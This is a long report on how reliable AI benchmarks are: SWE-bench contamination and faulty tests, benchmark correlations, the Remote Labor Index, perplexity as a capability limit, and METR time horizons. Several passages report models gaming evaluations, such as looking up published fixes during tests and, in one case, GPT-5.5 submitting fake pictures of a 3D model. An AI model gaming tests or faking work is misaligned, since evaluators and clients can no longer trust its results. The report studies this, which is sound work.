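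Commercial games are a weaker version of this test. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff, but it could have learned a lot from text about the first Slay the Spire.

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, identical except that one practises on puzzles and games resembling ARC-AGI. If the copy without the practice scored nearly as well on the third version, targeted training could not explain the jump, but if it scored only a few percent, the gain would be mostly narrow. An AI company could run this experiment on a smaller model, but outsiders can't run it on the leading ones because they lack the training data and computing power.

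## SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can repair real software. The best models solved about a third of its problems in mid-2024 and 95 percent in June 2026. Unlike the private ARC-AGI puzzles, these problems have solutions on the public web. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the answers and many of the tests rejected correct repairs. Models became much better at programming over those two years, but the scores don't reliably measure how much.

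### Real faults, graded by tests

Users of open-source software report faults in public posts called issues. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, each paired with the pull request that fixed it.

The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix. After it changes the code, a program runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the model's changes haven't broken anything else. The model gets the point only if every test passes.

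The tests come from the original pull request. Its author wrote them to check one particular repair, so a different repair that works just as well may fail them. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed fair.

### The rise in scores

The early scores below come from Epoch AI's runs on 95 of the problems, which METR (2026) used in a study of code quality. The later scores come from Anthropic and cover all 500 problems. Anthropic released the model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

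| Model | Released | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 32% | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 54% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 63% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 64% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 66% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% | Anthropic |
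| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% | Anthropic |

Part of the increase from 66 to 80.8 percent came from a change of harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores rose significantly when the organisation upgraded its harness in February 2026. By OpenAI's count, the record rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before that. Progress seemed to have stalled at about 80 percent until Claude Mythos Preview scored 13 points more than Claude Opus 4.6.

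### What OpenAI's audit found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the stall came from the models or the problems. At least six engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems.

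The most common fault, found in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one case, the tests call a function named get_annotation. That name does not appear in the issue, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent of problems, the tests checked for behavior the issue did not describe. For example, one pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description covered only one.

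About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16 percent, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10 percent. If no model could solve any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, just above the record at the time.

Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved about 470 of the 500 problems. Even if that included all 418 problems without known faults, it must also have solved more than 50 of the faulty ones. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

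Memorization explains some of these successes. In one problem from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

But a strong model could earn some of these points legitimately, for instance by fixing all three faults in the mathematical function. The audit may also have been too pessimistic. METR had project maintainers review 31 repairs that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid repair for only one issue. That sample is small, and a repair can be wrong even when the test is unfair, so METR's finding is compatible with the audit's.

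### What the models remembered

OpenAI tested for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solutions and could vary its approach. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

All three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the rule for valid usernames that the fix had changed and the line numbers of the change.

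This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not say how many points this added to their scores. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often four other models, most of them small, showed similar knowledge. Experts revealed each issue piece by piece and noted when a model supplied details it had not yet been shown. Every model did so on more than 65 percent of the problems, and on more than 18 percent it recalled part of the repair or tests.

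The lower figure is safer because models can often guess which file needs changing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench problems and up to 53 percent on other problems.

### Looking up the answer during the test

A model that has not memorized a fix may still find it if the harness gives it internet access or leaves later versions of the code in the project's files. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination. Epoch AI blocks both routes in its runs of SWE-bench Verified, but other testers may not.

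In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect for Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Jain ran models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a sister benchmark that covers nine programming languages, with and without access to the published repairs.

| SWE-bench Multilingual | Answers within reach | Answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
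| Gain | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |

About 60 percent of the apparent progress between the two models came from looking up answers. The newer model was better at programming, but it was also much more likely to look up the fix. The scores of OpenAI's models generally fell less when Jain blocked access to the answers.

This kind of jump is easiest to recognise when it appears on only one benchmark. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model that the company Poolside was training. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, rose by 20 percent over a weekend. It had not improved like that on other tests, and the team soon discovered that it was finding the fixes in the projects' records.

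### Repairs that pass the tests but are not fit to use

A project may not want an AI-written repair even if it passes the tests legitimately. METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written repairs for 95 of the benchmark's problems, without telling them who wrote the code. For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent.

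After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 points below their test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests. They rejected some repairs for style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the fault.

The gap between test scores and acceptance is well established for these models, but whether it was growing is less clear. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

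*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make software faster, also found a gap in real projects. Maintainers merged 41 percent of the changes from AI agents and 80 percent of those from people. Among changes that a reviewer had formally approved, the rates were almost equal, at 95 and 96 percent. Most of the difference came from changes without formal approval, where maintainers merged 12 percent of those from agents and 61 percent of those from people. Some of that may reflect trust in familiar colleagues rather than code quality.

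*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 AI-written pull requests after projects had merged them. The odds that one needed a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. If 10 percent of human changes needed a fix, about 15 percent of AI-written changes would.

### How much of the gain carries over

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its 731 public problems come from different projects and often require changes to several files. The best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

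*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the tasks and blocked internet access during the test. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 that remained. As with FrontierMath, faulty problems had made models look less capable than they were. Every system tested had failed the same 18 tasks before the team corrected the instructions, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. But the original code fixes were public before the models came out, so Dan and colleagues can't rule out that the models memorised them.

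Senior SWE-Bench, a newer test from the company Snorkel, gives a better idea of what carries over. It reports how often a model's code works and how often it also meets standards of good design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives results for two models that also appear in R&D World's (2026) table of SWE-bench scores.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Rise in log-odds |
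|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.0% | 0.6 |
| Senior SWE-Bench, working code | 39.8% | 46.5% | 0.3 |
| Senior SWE-Bench, well-designed code | 25.0% | 29.1% | 0.2 |

By this comparison, between a quarter and a third of the gain on SWE-bench Verified carried over to the newer test. This estimate is rough because the gain on Verified is based on only 32 problems, and because the same improvement would raise scores less on the newer test if its tasks vary more in difficulty.

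The larger jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview carried over better to other benchmarks. The scores in Anthropic's Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026) imply that log-odds rose by 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified, 1.1 on Pro and 0.7 on Multilingual. They rose by 0.9, about two thirds of the Verified gain, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which uses command-line tasks rather than published bug fixes.

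Rankings of different companies' models are less stable. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 21 points on SWE-bench Pro. Its lead is 8.6 points on CursorBench, which uses private code, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On Senior SWE-Bench, GPT-5.5 is 10 points ahead on working code but 13 points behind on well-designed code.

The lower scores on new tests are not themselves evidence of contamination. Deveci and Ataman (2025) looked at 52 benchmarks in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* and found that scores usually drop when a harder one arrives. They note that the reason could be either the greater difficulty or contamination of the older test.

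### Checking for contamination

One way to check for leaked answers is to compare scores on held-out problems with scores on the rest, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath, but this only works if the two groups are equally hard. Keeping problems secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tests. The benchmark's owner may also have an interest in the result, as Cursor does because it sells its own coding model.

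Testers can also use problems that are newer than the model's training data, which benchmarks such as SWE-rebench collect continuously. Chen and colleagues point out that these collections are small and cover fewer kinds of issue. The collections also need constant replacement, because the next generation of models may train on them. If the new problems happen to be easier, scores will jump even if the models haven't improved.

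A third check is to rewrite the questions and see whether scores fall. Chen and colleagues reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. To test whether rewriting had made the problems harder, the team did the same to problems newer than the models, and the success rate held steady. This suggests that the models had relied on familiarity with the older code. It doesn't show that they had memorised the fixes, because renaming everything in Django also stops them from using ordinary knowledge of how Django works.

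Paraphrasing test questions can also fail to reveal contamination. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 new tasks, each with four possible answers and a private fact that determined the right one. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Training on the facts raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points. When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the advantage was still 3.2 to 10.3 points. A tester who only compared scores on the original and paraphrased tasks would have seen almost no drop and might have concluded that the models were uncontaminated.

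When testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic avoided this problem on one benchmark by changing the answers as well as the questions. CharXiv Reasoning asks about charts in scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of its questions and answers in the training data. Staff rewrote 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model reciting the old answers would get the new versions wrong, but Claude Mythos Preview scored higher on them than on the originals, as did Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

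This is good evidence that the models were reading the charts. It doesn't rule out a small effect from memory, because the margin of error on 100 questions is about 7 points at scores like these, and the new versions may have been slightly easier.

Changing the answer to a software problem is much harder, because a different fault needs different tests. For the SWE-bench family, Anthropic instead had a model compare each repair with the original and estimate the probability that it was memorised. Removing the flagged problems, 8 to 15 percent of each benchmark, reduced Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13 points before filtering, so copied repairs explain only a small part of it. The filter would probably miss subtler memorisation, such as remembering which file contains the fault or what name the tests expect.

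## Whether scores on different benchmarks rise together

Gains on SWE-bench Verified only partly carried over to other coding tests. It is harder to tell whether gains carry over between subjects, for example from mathematics to office work. If performance in all subjects depends on one general ability, a jump on one benchmark is a reason to expect jumps on the others. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest, but this could happen even if the abilities were separate.

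### Finding a shared dimension

Researchers use principal component analysis to look for a shared dimension. The method finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models. Here is a made-up example with four models and three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Average | Lean towards mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | +10 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 | −10 |
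| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 | −10 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 | +10 |

In this case the best weights are equal, so the first component is each model's average score. It accounts for 88 percent of the variance, the total squared distance of the scores from each test's mean of 50. The second component is the combination uncorrelated with the average that explains the most remaining variance. Here that is the lean, half the gap between a model's mathematics and coding scores, which accounts for the other 12 percent.

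These two numbers are enough to rebuild the table. A model's mathematics score is its average plus its lean, its coding score is its average minus its lean, and its science score is its average. If scores on the tests were unrelated and equally spread out, each component would account for about a third of the variance.

### One large dimension and a small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the ECI. The first component accounts for about half the variance. With 30 unrelated benchmarks, the average component would account for about 3 percent. The first component's weights are all positive and fairly similar, so a model with a high value does well on nearly all the benchmarks. However, Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from the nearest neighbours in the data, which may make models look more alike than they are.

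The second component is much smaller and barely stands out from what random data would produce. It has large positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and large negative weights on tests of images and video and on FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values are all Claude models and the five with the lowest are all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

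This fits Anthropic's priorities at the time. The company had concentrated on coding and long tasks that use tools, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In June 2026, however, Claude Fable 5 led FrontierMath Tier 4.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, looked for dimensions shared across benchmarks. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them, describing each model with one number, then two, and so on. The predictions were most accurate with two numbers per model and got worse with more.

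The larger of their two dimensions is again general capability, and all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it. The smaller one has coding and long documents at one end, and competition mathematics and web search at the other. It resembles Claudiness in that four of the five models nearest the coding end are Claude models, but the match is only partial because web search, which uses tools, is at the opposite end.

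Zeng and Papailiopoulos's program, BenchPress, predicts a model's benchmark scores by working in log-odds and combining the model's average, the benchmark's average and a correction based on two dimensions. When they hid half of each model's scores, the program's median error was 4.6 percentage points.

They also tested BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5.1, training it only on models released before the one being tested. The median error was 9.2 points when BenchPress received one of the new model's scores, 4.8 when it received five and 2.6 when it received ten. The last figure understates the prediction error, because the researchers counted every score they had supplied as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 known scores and BenchPress receives ten of them, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest error among the 15 scores it had to predict.

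BenchPress's usual error is about 5 points, so it could show that a 30-point jump is out of line with a model's other scores, but it couldn't reliably show this for a 5-point jump. It is also least reliable for models unlike any in its data, which may well include a model that has just made a large jump.

### Whether models are becoming more specialised

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single component, known as g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar component in AI models. Across 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

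Krakauer then grouped models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks. The general component's share was 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent for those released in the next six months, and 64 percent for those released after that, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer takes this decline as a sign of growing specialisation, with some models better at long reasoning and others at broad recall.

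The 64 percent comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second dimension. The general component's share can also fall when models become more equal in strength, even if none becomes more specialised. If the averages in the made-up table ran from 35 to 65 instead of from 20 to 80, and every model's lean stayed the same, the share would drop from 88 to 65 percent. When Krakauer analysed the new and old models together instead of separately, the share stayed above 90 percent.

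Scores on verbal and visual tests give better evidence of uneven progress. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*) gave models from 2024 parts of a standard adult intelligence test. The models mostly scored at or above the 98th percentile for people on verbal comprehension and working memory. On visual puzzles, all but one scored below the 1st percentile.

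The team then wrote 428 questions that covered a wider range of difficulty and gave them to several generations of Gemini and OpenAI models. From Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the odds of a correct answer rose more than 50-fold, but some skills improved much more than others. Two of the tests used the same kind of algebra puzzle about balanced scales, one in words and the other in pictures. The Gemini models came close to mastering the written puzzles but improved much more slowly on the picture puzzles. They also made little progress at spotting what was missing from an image.

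The mathematics was the same in both tests, so improving at algebra was not enough to solve the picture version. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a limit in how the models are built, but they accept that a shortage of visual training data could also explain the gap. Most of the scores in the BenchPress table are for mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge, so a general dimension found in them may be less informative about visual work.

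### Why correlation does not prove one ability

Epoch AI describes two ways a general dimension could arise, both of which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

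In the deep world, a model that jumps in mathematics should also get better at office work without extra training, whereas in the contingent world it gets better at office work only if the developer has trained it for that too. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks somewhat stronger evidence. That spending isn't conclusive, because practice on specialised tasks might also improve other skills.

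Researchers could test models on a kind of task that was not in their training and see whether the models that score higher on other benchmarks also score higher on this one. Outsiders can't easily design such a test because they don't know what the models were trained on.

Scores also rise together because newer models are better at most things. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The general component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, but every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated.

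Release dates therefore don't explain most of the pattern. But two models released in the same month can have very different training budgets, and a bigger budget can improve many separate skills.

Saturated tests distort the picture in the other direction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, GPT-4o 88.7 and GPT-4.1 90.2. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. Differences between the best models are now so small that chance and prompt wording matter a great deal.

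Scores on a saturated test can stop rising with scores on other tests even if the underlying abilities are still rising together. Krakauer's figure of 64 percent came from four benchmarks, including MMLU. His method also rescales the scores on every benchmark to have the same spread, which magnifies small differences. Saturation may therefore explain part of the apparent fall.

### The Remote Labor Index

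The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes the index's 240 projects, which come from freelancers on Upwork. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and are worth more than $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

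The agent receives the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Human reviewers compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

| Date of result | Model or agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
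| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Part of the rise up to July came from a better harness, in which a second AI agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it found nothing more to fix or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, its score would still have been 14.6 percent.

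Human review is slow, but AI reviewers are not yet a good substitute. 新智元 reports that an automated reviewer calibrated on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

The last rise, from about 21 to 41.3 percent, is too large to be luck. On 240 projects it would mean 99 successes instead of about 50. But the July results show that harnesses and budgets also affect scores, so the rise reflects ability alone only if the models had similar ones.

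The same models' other scores only partly match this rise. In log-odds, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.0 on the Remote Labor Index and by 0.8 on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The ARC-AGI-3 lead disappears with adapted harnesses.

Claude Opus 5.5 also does well on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which include banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 percent on these tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Either Fable 5.2 improved a great deal on Fable 5.1, or APEX and the Remote Labor Index require different skills. The second explanation is plausible because the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, audio and video work, while Mercor tests work in office software.

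OpenAI's models allow a comparison over a longer period.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.43% | 62.7% | 6.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 75% | 97.6% | 2.6 |
| Remote Labor Index | 6.3% | about 21% | 1.4 |

All three scores rose, but by very different amounts. A single general ability could still explain the unequal rises, because scores climb more steeply with ability on some tests than on others, and ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule exaggerates early gains. But a prediction of how much more freelance work GPT-6 Astra could do, based on its ARC-AGI-3 jump, would have been far too high.

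### Measuring text prediction instead

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes measuring a model by how well it predicts unseen text after pre-training, before reinforcement learning or any other later stage. This measure needs no set of tasks. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, and that later methods mainly put this intelligence to use.

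At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), so a lower loss means better prediction. If p is always 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p is always 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely fragments.

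OpenAI measures its models on private code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematics problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that they would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

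*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that text prediction has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks became obsolete. However, it doesn't always reflect jumps in benchmark scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the text-prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. That period includes o1, o3 and GPT-5, so the loss didn't reflect the jump that came with reasoning models.

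The loss then fell sharply, starting with GPT-5.3. This suggests that better pre-training contributed to GPT-6 Astra's high scores, something the ECI trend alone could not show. But Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured the loss, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text.

OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alone can change the loss. Suppose a model gives each of two fragments a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51 per fragment. If a new system joins them into one fragment, that fragment has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02, even though the model predicts the text exactly as well as before.

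Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit, including that it leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists Kaplan's figures, which pair OpenAI's loss values with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

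| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 is better than o3 at predicting text but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which also lacks long reasoning, so loss may still be a good guide to scores when models have had similar post-training.

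Kaplan also objects that developers can shift a model's loss by changing the training set-up or the format of the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its loss would make it look weaker than it is because it would predict ordinary text badly.

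Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls but not the loss values. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

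## Time horizons and tests of AI research work

METR's time horizon measures AI ability by how long tasks take a skilled person, which most people find easier to understand than a point on the ECI or a small drop in loss. Its steep rise is some of the best-known evidence that AI progress is speeding up. By spring 2026, however, the best models' horizons were close to the length of METR's longest tasks, and the estimates became very uncertain. METR has since added longer tasks and tests of research judgement, at which models are still weak.

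### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task.

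METR timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience as they worked on the tasks. When several people succeed at a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours.

Each AI model then tries each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fit a separate curve to each model's results:

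P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, except that the difficulty of a task comes from human working time instead of the models' results. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β.

Suppose a model completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Each time the tasks become four times as long, the odds fall to a quarter, so β is 1. The 50 percent horizon is two hours and the 80 percent horizon is half an hour.

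If the next model has the same slope but a horizon of four hours instead of two, it will complete 67 percent of two-hour tasks instead of 50, and 33 percent of eight-hour tasks instead of 20. A fairly modest rise in success rates can therefore double the horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and models are usually several times faster at tasks they can do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed at another third, and its results on the rest varied.

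### How quickly the horizon has doubled

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. More recent models give shorter doubling times.

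| Models in the trend | When estimated | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 2025 | 207 days (about 7 months) | 3.4-fold |
| 2024 | 2025 | 143 days (just under 5 months) | 5.9-fold |
| 2024 and 2025 | Early 2026 | About 3.5 months | 11-fold |
| Recent models | November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task set, now about 230 tasks, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

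The same method gave a doubling time of only about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this may be because the benchmark's human times assume an engineer who already knows the code. If those times are too short for the easier tasks, the method underestimates the horizons of early models and overestimates the speed of later progress.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans also may not add the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how the two are related. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model whose time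 horizon crossed the 2-to-30-minute range would appear to jump without having improved much. But o3 was already past that range in April 2025, so this can't explain the fast growth since then.

### Near the end of the task set

To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, METR needs enough tasks the model usually fails. The task set it used until November 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length.

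| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally and says it is very hard to tell levels of ability apart in this range.

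When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models were tested on the same tasks, so they share some of their errors, and the comparison is somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest. Even so, these results can't show whether Claude Mythos Preview was a small or a large improvement.

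Choices about the analysis also matter more when a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty that made the fitted curves slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones. At the recent pace, 20 percent is about a month of progress. METR then tried several other reasonable changes, and most lowered the estimates further.

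| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

In the second row, giving the model more successes lowers its 50 percent horizon because of how the curve is fitted. Under the formula, a model this strong should succeed at very short tasks almost every time. Occasional failures on those tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50 percent horizon drops to 9 hours while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubles, to just over two hours.

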